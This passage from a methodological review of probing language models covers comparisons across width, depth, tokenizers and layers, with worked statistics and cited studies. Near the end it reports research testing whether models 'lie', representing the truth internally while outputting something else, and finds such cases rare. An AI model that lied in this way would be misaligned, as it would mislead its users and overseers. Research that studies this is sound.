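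Giving both probes the same number of training examples per dimension creates a new difference, because the wider model's probe is then trained on more words and contexts. It is safer to give both probes the same large training set and to repeat the comparison at several smaller sizes. Width is a less likely explanation for one model's lead if the lead holds at every size than if it appears only when data are scarce.

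The second remedy is to project both models' hidden states to the same width. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) did this for three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The probes read the hidden state at the last position of a question, before the model had generated anything, and predicted, for instance, whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. Kazei standardised each model's hidden states, reduced each one to 16 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and trained a linear probe on the result. Kazei fitted the first two steps only on the training folds, so no information leaked from the test data.

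The directions of greatest variance may not be the ones that matter for the property. In Qwen3-1.7B, the line joining the average refusal to the average wrong answer lay almost entirely in the plane of the first two principal components. The probe's direction did not, and it was 63 degrees from that line. Keeping only a few components can therefore remove part of the signal, and may remove more of it in one model than in another. Kazei repeated the analysis with 4 to 64 components to check that the results did not depend on the choice of 16.

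Learning the projection together with the probe avoids this loss but doesn't fully equalise the probes' capacity, because a learned map to 256 dimensions has about 197,000 weights at width 768 and more than a million at width 4,096.

### Norms and regularisation

The third remedy for unequal width is regularisation, but the same penalty strength does not restrict both models' probes equally. If one model's hidden states have ten times the norm of the other's, its probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, so a penalty on squared weights is a hundredth as large. Standardising each coordinate first removes this difference in scale. The researcher should then search the same range of penalty strengths for each model and choose the one that performs best on validation data, since the best strength also depends on width and on how noisy the hidden states are.

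Norms cause a different problem for the mixing weights that Tenney and colleagues used to locate properties in BERT. If layer 0 has vectors of length 1 and layer 6 has vectors of length 20, layer 0 needs 20 times layer 6's weight to contribute equally.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found this problem in XLNet, a relative of BERT. They measured the vector norms of 500 tokens at every layer. BERT's norms were similar throughout, but XLNet's were far smaller in the embedding layer than in any other layer. An earlier study had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight there compensates for small vectors and does not indicate how much information the layer contains. They suggest normalising the vectors before mixing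 them, and for their main analysis they probed each layer separately.

### Tokens, positions and labels

Two tokenizers may split the same text differently, so a comparison should attach labels to whole words, use the same test words for both models, and combine the pieces of a split word in the same way, for example by averaging their vectors. Even then, a split can make a word's inflection easier to detect at layer 0 in one model than in the other. Reporting a separate score for words that both tokenizers keep whole shows how much splitting affects the comparison. Using the same test words also makes it possible to compare the probes with McNemar's test.

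The choice of token position matters most when one model reads in both directions and the other only from left to right. In "they love music", a left-to-right model's hidden state at "love" cannot contain anything about "music", however capable the model is. A probe meant to test what a model has computed about the whole sentence should therefore read a position after the sentence ends. If the aim is to test what information is available at the word itself, the missing context is a real difference between the models, caused by their architectures.

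Some labels also differ between models. Kazei's probes predict whether each model's own answer is correct, wrong or a refusal, so the proportions of the classes depend on the model. If one model answers 75% of questions wrongly and another 50%, a probe that always predicts "wrong" scores 75% on the first and 50% on the second, so an accuracy of 80% is a much smaller improvement for the first. For comparisons on two public question sets, Kazei therefore drew 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of each class and retrained the probes on each. This did not correct for grading errors, which may have been more common for some models than others, because Qwen3-1.7B graded all the models' answers, including its own.

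### Choosing the best layer

Papers often compare two models by the highest accuracy that each reaches at any layer. This favours the deeper model even if the property is equally readable in both. With 500 test items and a true accuracy of 0.8, a measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. Suppose that every layer has the same true accuracy and that the errors are independent. The highest of 12 measured accuracies then lies on average 1.63 standard errors above the truth, and the highest of 80 lies 2.43 above it. The best layer of a 12-layer model would overstate the accuracy by about 2.9 points and the best layer of an 80-layer model by about 4.3. The deeper model would appear 1.4 points better for no reason except its depth.

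These figures are upper bounds, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their probes tend to fail on the same items. Kazei acknowledges the same bias in a comparison of the best of 29 probe layers with the best of only four baselines, which see the question's text but no hidden states. The probe would score slightly higher even if the hidden states added nothing, so Kazei warns against trusting margins of a couple of points. The probe for refusals beat the best baseline by only 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 7.4 on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B.

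Choosing the layer on validation data and then scoring only that layer on the test set removes the bias. The same applies to every other choice, including the penalty, the token position and the number of training epochs. A larger test set also reduces the standard error and the two overstatements, which are all ten times smaller with 50,000 items.

A small difference may remain after these corrections. Zhu and colleagues point out that if two setups differ by only about half a point in a pilot study, there may be no real difference for more data to reveal. They suggest splitting the data into six folds and rotating which ones are used for validation and testing. If the two models perform almost the same in all six runs, the researcher should report finding no difference.

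### Absolute and relative depth

If probe accuracy peaks at layer 9 of a 12-layer model and at layer 27 of a 36-layer model, both peaks are three quarters of the way through. Whether they count as being in the same place depends on what determines their position.

Absolute depth suits processes that need a fixed number of layers. The early gains that Kunz and Kuhlmann measured in BERT models may be an example, since context first becomes available at layer 1 whether a model has 12 layers or 80. On a relative scale, this would seem to happen much earlier in the deeper model. Relative depth suits changes that happen as a model prepares its output, such as the fall in lemma accuracy towards the last layers, since these depend on how close the layer is to the end.

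No single scale aligns both ends of two models of different depth, so it is best to plot accuracy against both absolute and relative depth. A claim that a property appears "earlier" in one model is much stronger if it holds on both scales. For summary numbers on the relative scale, the researcher can probe the same number of evenly spaced layers in each model, such as every second layer of a 24-layer model and every layer of a 12-layer one. This also equalises the number of layers searched.

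### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues avoided several of these problems by comparing three models of the same size, each with 12 layers and a width of 768. The models differ in their training tasks. BERT predicts masked words. XLNet predicts words in random order, each from the ones it has already seen. ELECTRA detects which words in a sentence a second network has replaced.

The probes covered five tasks, and Fayyaz and colleagues report two scores for each. The first is F1, which combines precision and recall, for a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers. The second is compression, which is higher when the labels take fewer bits to transmit, at the single best layer. The table gives F1 and then compression:

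| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 94.18 / 15.25 | 93.93 / 14.13 | 94.77 / 16.15 |
| Named entities | 95.61 / 16.87 | 95.51 / 15.46 | 96.07 / 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 90.91 / 13.94 | 90.56 / 13.32 | 91.69 / 14.44 |
| Coreference | 91.17 / 4.58 | 91.34 / 3.97 | 92.94 / 5.88 |
| Relations between nouns | 80.63 / 3.04 | 82.07 / 2.97 | 82.41 / 3.37 |

ELECTRA has the highest scores throughout, though its lead over BERT in compression for named entities is only 0.01. Whether BERT or XLNet scores higher depends on the measure. On coreference, XLNet has the higher F1 (91.34 against 91.17) but lower compression (3.97 against 4.58). The same reversal occurs for relations between nouns.

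The two scores measure different things and also cover different layers, since the F1 probe can combine information from the whole network while compression describes one layer. XLNet might spread its information about coreference over more layers, or its hidden states might support good final accuracy but require more training examples. Measuring both scores on the same layers would separate these explanations. Chance may also account for part of the reversal. The coreference test set has 27,800 items, so a score of about 91% has a standard error of roughly 0.17 points, which is as large as XLNet's lead in F1.

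Comparing the models layer by layer shows more than either summary. On coreference, XLNet has higher compression than BERT at layers 1 to 5, the same at layer 6 and lower from layer 7 onwards. The difference is larger for named entities, where XLNet's compression is higher at layer 4 (15.46 against 14.15) but much lower at layer 12 (10.84 against 15.64). A study that probed only layer 4 and one that probed only the last layer would reach opposite conclusions about which model encodes named entities better.

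To summarise where each model holds linguistic information, Fayyaz and colleagues computed the centre of gravity from compression. They report that it lies earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA than in BERT. The differences are small in absolute terms. For coreference, the layer scores in their appendix give centres of 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.8 for ELECTRA, whereas a flat curve would give 6.0. BERT and XLNet both peak at layer 9. Subtracting each model's layer 0 score first gives 6.5, 7.9 and 8.3, which keeps the order and separates XLNet further from the other two.

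The pattern for ELECTRA is less general. For named entities, ELECTRA's compression peaks at layer 6 and BERT's at layer 9, and ELECTRA's centre of gravity is slightly earlier (6.4 against 6.5). The finding for XLNet is firmer, and a different kind of test supports it. Fayyaz and colleagues trained natural language inference classifiers on each layer and found that the most useful layers were shallow in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and deeper in ELECTRA.

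Fine-tuning can change these profiles. After Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on natural language inference, XLNet's compression for named entities at the last layer fell from 10.84 to 5.38, while BERT's fell only from 15.64 to 13.60. Two models should therefore be compared at the same stage of training, unless the aim is to measure the effect of fine-tuning.

### Equal accuracy with different encodings

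Even after these corrections, equal accuracy does not show that two models encode a property in the same way. Multiplying every hidden state in a model by the same invertible matrix would generally make an existing linear probe fail, but a newly trained one could reach the original accuracy. Two models trained from different random weights need not encode the property along the same directions, and their hidden states may differ in width.

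In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained probes to tell important reasoning steps from removable ones, calling a step important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

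In the first test, they passed one model's reasoning text through a second model and trained new probes on the second model's hidden states, keeping the labels from the first model. These probes did as well as probes on the first model's own hidden states, and the two sets of probes mostly agreed on individual steps. The agreement is informative because two probes that are each right on 80% of the steps could agree on as few as 60% of them.

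The second test used the probes without retraining. Because the models differ in width, Nikankin and colleagues first fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states at the next-to-last layer to the other's. They then applied the second model's probe to the mapped states. Results on HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, for three of the models were:

| Source of the hidden states | GPT-OSS-20B probe | DeepSeek 1.5B probe | DeepSeek 7B probe |
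|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 58.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 50.1 | 78.2 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 53.0 | 67.8 | 79.3 |

The three probes score within about one point of each other when each is tested on the model it was trained on, but between 50.1% and 68.7% on other models. Transfer works better between the two DeepSeek models, which belong to the same family. This suggests that the models make a similar distinction between steps but store it along different directions.

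Nikankin and colleagues caution that the linear map may have lost the part of the hidden state that the probes use. The map produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to the true ones, but this is weak evidence that it kept that part. If all of a model's hidden states share a common component five times as long as the part that varies between steps, a map that reproduces only the common component reaches 0.98. Training a new probe on the mapped states would help settle the question. If it recovered the original accuracy, the information would have survived the mapping and only the direction would be wrong. The probes also received states from text that another model had written, which alone could lower their accuracy.

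Probes can transfer between closely related models. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained probes to identify which step of a solution a hidden state comes from, and applied them across base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-distilled variants. Accuracy stayed above 0.90, probably because further training left much of the original representation in place. The layer profiles still differed, and the steps separated at earlier layers and more clearly in the two variants with further training. Comparing accuracy by layer is therefore not enough to tell whether two models encode a property along similar directions.

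A probe may also fail to transfer between datasets within one model. On Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's probe for correct answers kept about 81% of its advantage over the majority answer when applied to other question sets, but the advantage collapsed on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Comparing only the highest accuracy within each dataset would not show this difference.

### Ranking many models under one protocol

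Scores from separate papers are rarely comparable, because the papers use different tasks, probes and data. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes*, reviewed 274 probing studies and found that only three models had been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks. They built a benchmark of 208 English datasets covering the structure of words and sentences, meaning, reasoning and discourse, and used one protocol to test 59 models on it. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on each model's last layer with five random seeds. They ranked the models by mean winning rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

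A good reason to rank models this way is that the protocol works for any model that produces vectors, even one that cannot follow instructions. When Waldis and colleagues compared their rankings with those from a benchmark that asks models about grammar in prompts, the rank correlation was only 0.05, and most of the prompted models had scored below chance. The probe scores were also stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds. A winning rate gives equal weight to datasets with different score scales, but it also counts a win by a tenth of a point as much as a win by twenty points.

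The ranking also depended little on the amount of training data. Waldis and colleagues built a version of the benchmark with 1/32 of the training examples, and a model's rank in it typically stayed within about 1.5 places of its rank in the full benchmark. If the order were largely due to overfitting by wide models, cutting the data should have changed it more. But Waldis and colleagues checked selectivity only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters to save computing time, which leaves out the widest models, whose probes can memorise the most.

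Width also probably does not explain why bidirectional models did better than left-to-right models. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, the bidirectional models had a mean winning rate of 52%, and the left-to-right ones 21%. Even a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT at tagging the most common words, although the larger model's probe had far more weights. Waldis and colleagues attribute this to left-to-right models not seeing the words that follow. The result therefore concerns what a probe can read at a word's own position, and does not show that a small BERT encodes more grammar than a large modern model.

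The benchmark's largest limitation is that it uses only the last layer, as Waldis and colleagues acknowledge. For example, XLNet's last layer was far behind BERT's on named entities, but its best layer was much closer. A low rank may therefore mean that a model represents the property poorly, or only that its last layers have specialised in producing output.

The comparisons before and after instruction tuning are easier to interpret, because the two versions of a model share their architecture and usually their tokenizer. On average, tuning raised the winning rate by 10 points for word structure and 5 for sentence structure, and lowered it by 3 for meaning. But the effect varied widely between models. For word structure, it ranged from a loss of 8 points in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to a gain of 41 in UL2 (20 billion parameters).

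## Comparing gaps within each model instead of raw accuracies

Even if one model's probe still scores higher than another's after these corrections, the first model may not do better at tasks that depend on the property. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes for sentence structure on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared the scores with the models' own judgments of English grammar. Higher probe scores did not reliably go with better judgments. A raw score reflects the property along with much else that differs between models. A gap, the difference between two scores from the same model, removes some of those other differences.

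### Syntax probes and grammatical judgments in 32 models

The main probe in the study, called the structural probe, tries to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. It learns a matrix B and measures the distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training brings this distance close to the number of links between the two words in the correct tree. To score a new sentence, the researcher joins its words into the tree with the smallest total distance and counts how many of the correct links it contains. If the correct tree has six links and the new tree includes four of them, the score is 67%. Agarwal and colleagues also used a variant that restricts B to a rotation and a rescaling of each coordinate. Their third probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of each link right.

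They trained the structural probe on every layer and kept the best one for each model. Before probing, they subtracted each word's layer 0 vector from its hidden state to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. In a residual stream, this leaves what the blocks added.

BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, measured grammatical judgment. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical contrast, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

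A model with better hidden states in general might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of static word vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. They then fitted a regression with one data point per model, first without the control score and then with it:

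BLiMP accuracy = β0 + β1 × (syntax probe score) + β2 × (control probe score)

For the structural probe alone, the slope β1 was 0.133, with a p-value of 0.117 and an adjusted R² of 0.049. This fit predicts that a model whose probe scores 10 points higher will score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and the probe explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models. Adding the control score lowered the slope to 0.109. The rotated variant gave similar figures, and the slope for the third probe was zero.

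These figures do not rule out a relationship. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.07 and 0.57. The scores also covered a narrow range, so noise hides more of any relationship. In the plots, the structural probe's scores lie roughly between 0.65 and 0.80 and BLiMP accuracy between 0.78 and 0.86. BLiMP accuracy also adds some noise, because models that read in both directions do not assign a sentence an ordinary probability and need a substitute score. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review from 2026, notes that BLiMP covers syntax only partly, even for English.

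Agarwal and colleagues also examined BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Only anaphor agreement, which concerns words such as "himself" and "herself", was significantly related to any syntax probe after correction for multiple tests. They are cautious about this result because most models were already close to 100% on it, and because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, a task it has no obvious connection with. However, the control score does not explain the anaphor result, since adding it barely changed the structural probe's slope (from 0.165 to 0.168).

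The tests within single models are more convincing, since a narrow range between models cannot explain their results. For four difficult sentence types, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe recovered the one link that matters for the judgment, such as the link between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four types, the probe's result on a sentence matched the model's result on the pair in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. If a probe finds the link in half of the sentences and its successes are unrelated to the model's, the expected match rate is 50% whatever the model's accuracy. The probe's success was therefore a weak predictor of whether the model would judge the pair correctly.

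*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022), however, used probe scores from 25 models, all derived from five pretrained ones, to predict how well the models would perform after fine-tuning, and reports smaller errors than a baseline. This older result is compatible with the newer one, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that it can use information its hidden states already contain, whereas BLiMP tests the probabilities a model assigns without fine-tuning. Using information already in the hidden states is close to what a probe does.

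### Why a gap cancels some differences between models

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) collected BLiMP results from 25 papers and found that models rank in much the same order on every phenomenon. Most of the variation within a phenomenon came from how good each model was at BLiMP overall. A high score on subject–verb agreement, for example, mostly reflects a generally strong model. Probe scores may contain a similar general component, along with effects of width and tokenizer. One can write this as

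score = property + shift

where the shift is everything that raises or lowers all of a model's probe scores together. If a baseline score from the same model contains the same shift, subtracting it removes the shift. The comparison between models A and B then becomes a difference of differences:

(score of A − baseline of A) − (score of B − baseline of B)

Differences between test sets can cancel in the same way. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that syntax probes do worse on links between distant words and on deeply nested ones, while a word's predictability has little effect. A test set with longer sentences will therefore lower raw scores in any model. Taking the gap between the probe and its baseline on the same sentences removes part of that effect.

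The cancellation is only partial because few influences shift both scores equally. An influence on only one of the scores doesn't cancel at all. If a researcher picks the best of 80 layers using the test data, the selected score is too high but the layer 0 score is not, so the gap contains the whole error. The gap also includes sampling noise from both scores. Subtraction requires both scores to be in the same units. Agarwal and colleagues' control score was a rank correlation, which they could not have subtracted from a percentage of correct links, so including it as a second predictor was the reasonable choice.

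### Which gap answers which question

| Gap | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer minus layer 0 | How much easier to read have the layers made the property? | It leaves little room for a model with informative embeddings |
| Trained minus untrained model | How much did training add to what the architecture provides? | It depends on which weights are random and on the probe's training-set size |
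| Real task minus control task (selectivity) | How far does the probe exceed its ability to memorise arbitrary labels? | It rises when a layer loses word identity |
| Probe minus the model's own answers | Is there readable information that the output does not reflect? | The probe learns from labelled examples, while the model may have none |

The gap in accuracy over layer 0 is a good measure for claims about what a model computes from context. Conditional probing is a fairer measure when deeper layers have lost some of the information in the embeddings. If two models split words into tokens very differently, a classifier trained only on the text can replace layer 0 as the baseline, because it is the same for both models.

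The accuracy gap between a trained and an untrained model is suited to claims about what the model learned in training. *Probing with Noise* (2022) uses a weaker baseline, a probe trained on randomly generated vectors. That probe can learn only how common each label is, so higher accuracy from a probe on the hidden states shows that they contain some information about the label, but not that the information came from training.

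Like selectivity, any of these gaps can grow just because the baseline falls, so both scores should appear next to the difference. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) favors probes that are both accurate and selective.

For a monitor, which only has to be accurate, raw error rates remain the better comparison.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers probe two models for the same property. They choose each model's layer on validation data and then score that layer and layer 0 on 1,000 test items:

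| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Gain over layer 0 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Share of layer 0's errors removed | 33% | 60% |

Model A's raw accuracy is 4 points higher than model B's. But B's layers improved on its embeddings by 18 points and A's by only 4, so B's gain is 14 points larger.

To see how certain this is, treat the four scores as independent. Their variances then add up, and the standard error of the difference in gains is

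√((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 1,000) = 0.022

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 14 ± 4.4 points for the difference between the gaps. The same calculation for the raw scores gives A a lead of 4 ± 2.6 points. Neither difference is likely to be due to sampling alone. The property is easier to read from A's hidden states, but B's layers do more to make it readable, so a paper that reports only one of these results could favor either model, depending on which result it reports.

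The same test items produce all four scores, so the scores are not independent. Suppose that, in model A, moving from layer 0 to the chosen layer corrects 60 items and spoils 20. The gain is still 4 points, but its interval narrows from ± 2.6 to ± 1.7, because the 920 items whose result did not change add almost no uncertainty. A paired bootstrap accounts for this dependence by drawing 1,000 items at random with replacement, recomputing all four scores and the difference in gains, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of those differences form the interval.

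### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Model A scored 0.88 at layer 0, so it could gain at most 12 points and could not have matched B's gain of 18. Measuring gains in points therefore favours the model with the lower starting score.

One correction is to divide the gain by the room available:

share of errors removed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A's probe makes 33% fewer errors at the chosen layer than at layer 0 (0.04 / 0.12), and B's makes 60% fewer (0.18 / 0.30). B's improvement is larger on both scales, but the difference is less certain on this one. The approximate 95% intervals, again treating the scores as independent, are 13% to 49% for A and 51% to 67% for B. A's interval is wide because it is based on only 120 errors at layer 0 and 80 at the chosen layer.

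The two scales can also rank the models differently. If A's chosen layer had scored 0.97, its gain would have been 9 points, half of B's, but it would have removed 75% of its errors, against 60% for B. Both figures are valid. Correcting a fixed number of items may be harder near the ceiling, where the remaining items are often the difficult ones, and dividing the gain by the remaining error is one way to account for this.

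The ceiling may be below 100%. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect probe would score about 97%. The room for improvement is then 9 points for A and 27 for B, and the original gains are 44% and 67% of that room.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, provides figures that show how much the scale can matter. The model was OLMo-2 1B, whose developers published many checkpoints from its training. At each checkpoint, linear probes tried to tell apart the two sentences in pairs from four datasets. In the first, one sentence contained a morally loaded word ("She betrayed the woman") and the other a neutral one ("She greeted the woman"). The second contrasted positive and negative adjectives. In the third, called compositional, the moral difference depended on context, as in lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother.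 The fourth contrasted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A separate classifier saw only which words each sentence contained. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracies, with the probe's accuracy averaged over all 16 layers after 36,000 training steps:

| Dataset | Words only | Probe | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | 0.960 | 10 | 71% |
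| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.976 | 18 | 88% |
| Compositional moral | 0.63 | 0.769 | 14 | 38% |
| Grammaticality | 0.59 | 0.774 | 18 | 45% |

By raw accuracy, the model seems to encode moral words far better than grammaticality. But moral words rank last in points gained over the word-only classifier and second in the share of errors removed. The gains are approximate because the two classifiers used different splits of the data, at least on the compositional pairs.

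A harder test of the compositional pairs avoids much of this ambiguity. Reblitz-Richardson trained both classifiers on three kinds of sentence and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words, so neither classifier could rely on words it had seen in training. On the finished model, the probe reached 84.8% and the word-only classifier 59.8%. This 25-point gap is better evidence that the hidden states combine words with their context.

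Probe results can also be measured with mutual information or cross-entropy instead of accuracy. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) describes a probe on Latin that scored slightly above 65% on average over grammatical attributes, about the same as always giving the most common label. Its normalised mutual information, which is zero when the representation reveals nothing about the label, was close to zero, so the failure was visible without a separate baseline. Differences in cross-entropy are less affected by the ceiling but more sensitive to overconfident probes.

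### Sizes and intervals instead of ranks

A ranking doesn't show whether the first model leads by 14 points or by a fifth of a point. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probed language models of different sizes for language learners' proficiency, using texts the learners had written. Averaged over all layers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to beat the 8-billion-parameter one, because one type of probe did unusually badly. Without that probe, the larger model led by 0.002, a gap so small that it is more useful to call the two models practically equal than to rank them.

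The same study shows that a gap can change with the test data. It measured performance by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The probes beat the baseline by 0.141 on texts from the same collections as the training data, but by only 0.043 on texts from other collections, where the best-scoring model also changed irregularly from layer to layer. A comparison should therefore state which kind of text the gap comes from, and preferably include at least one other kind.

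Intervals should also cover the variation between random seeds. *Probing with Noise* trains each probe 50 times, reports the average with a confidence interval, and treats two scores as indistinguishable if their intervals overlap. That rule is stricter than necessary. When two independent scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. Computing an interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

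### The gap between a probe and the model's own answers

A probe can sometimes recover a correct answer that the model does not give. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe at layer 15 can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The 73-point difference between these figures does not measure the gap, because balanced accuracy averages the success rates on both kinds of question, while 24.4% is the success rate on unanswerable questions alone.

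The underlying counts allow a better comparison. On the dataset, called SelfAware, the model abstained on 252 of 1,032 unanswerable questions and answered 1,696 of 2,337 answerable ones. Its balanced accuracy, if one treats abstaining as the judgment that a question has no answer, is

(252 / 1,032 + 1,696 / 2,337) / 2 = (24.4% + 72.6%) / 2 = 48.5%

Guessing would give 50%, so the gap is 49 points on the same scale as the probe. The model's decision to abstain was practically unrelated to whether the question had an answer, which the 24.4% figure alone doesn't show.

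Several things could account for part of this gap. The answerable questions came from existing question sets and the unanswerable ones from a separate effort, so a probe may partly detect differences in wording. A text-only baseline would show how much wording contributes. It may also be reasonable for a model to abstain on an answerable question if it cannot produce the answer. Finally, a small language model labelled which responses were abstentions, with a human check of only 15 responses.

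In Yoshida and colleagues' study of diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B was right about the direction of an arrow between two nodes only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They report that linear probes could nevertheless decode the direction, and conclude that the model has relevant signals it fails to use. But they counted any accuracy above chance as successful decoding, and the model's own 53.9% also meets that criterion. The evidence for a gap is the difference between the probe's accuracy and the model's, so a report should include the size of that difference. In pilot experiments, some probes scored almost perfectly by detecting which colours were present in a part of the image, without identifying the node in question. The researchers removed this shortcut by adding training images in which that node was missing and requiring the probe to label them as such.

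A cleaner design scores the probe and the model on the same items with the same measure. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) did this with minimal pairs like those in BLiMP. The probe's score was the share of pairs in which it ranked the grammatical sentence higher, and the model's score was the share in which it gave that sentence a higher probability. The probe's score minus the model's ranged from −13.4 to +6.89 percentage points and had a correlation of 0.791 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The model's probabilities did better in small models, but the probe often did better in large ones.

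This gap has a clearer meaning than either score alone, but the trend has at least two explanations. Larger models might contain more grammatical information that their probabilities do not reflect, or their wider hidden states might just allow better probes. Comparing models after projecting their hidden states to the same width would help separate these explanations. The averages also hide differences between grammatical phenomena. On some datasets, the probe did better than the model's probabilities in nearly all models, which would be unlikely if the gaps were random variation.

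Agreement on the overall score can still conceal disagreement on individual items. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older language models. They compared a linear probe for the correctness of an answer with direct answers, meaning whichever answer the model considered more probable. The three datasets contained yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ) and true or false statements (CREAK). The last column combines the probabilities from both methods in a weighted average:

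| Dataset and model | Direct answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain over probe |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain over probe |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was always more accurate than the model's direct answer. Earlier researchers had taken such results as a sign that language models "lie", meaning that they represent the truth but output something else. To test this, Liu and colleagues sorted the predictions by how confident each method was. If models do lie in this sense, then in many disagreements the probe should be confidently right and the direct answer confidently wrong.

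Such cases were rare, except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements occurred where the probe, the direct answer or both were uncertain. In one common pattern, the direct answer was confidently wrong while the probe was close to 50%. The probe did better in these cases mainly because it was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. In another pattern, each method did better on different questions. On BoolQ and SciQ, the direct answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, so combining the two methods could beat the probe alone, most clearly on SciQ.

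The large gap on CREAK needs particular caution because direct answers there were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt format per experiment in their main results. They think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK. The probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the model answered without any. To see how much this mattered, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's direct answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on BoolQ. At least part of the original gap therefore reflected the probe's extra training.

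A fair comparison should also use the probe's training data to improve the direct answers, for example by choosing the prompt and the probability threshold. A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct should also have to beat the model's own confidence in that answer.

Even if a gap survives these checks, the model may still use the property. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that models store syntactic information redundantly, so the probe and the model may rely on different copies. They designed a probe whose training encourages it to use all the copies, and found evidence that models use syntax where earlier methods had found none.

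### When accuracy stops changing

Gaps in accuracy become uninformative when both scores are near their ceiling. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, average probe accuracy on moral words reached about 95% after 4,000 training steps and then stayed there for the remaining 32,000. Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, called fragility, to detect changes that accuracy misses. The procedure adds random noise to the hidden states and records how much is needed to make the trained probe fail:

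critical noise = the smallest σ at which accuracy falls below 60%

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. A low critical noise means that the representation is fragile.

The measure works because accuracy does not measure how far each example lies from the probe's decision boundary. If a correctly classified example lies at distance m from the boundary, noise of size σ pushes it across with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, an example at distance 1 crosses the boundary 31% of the time, and one at distance 4 crosses 2% of the time. Two layers with the same accuracy can therefore have very different accuracies once noise is added.

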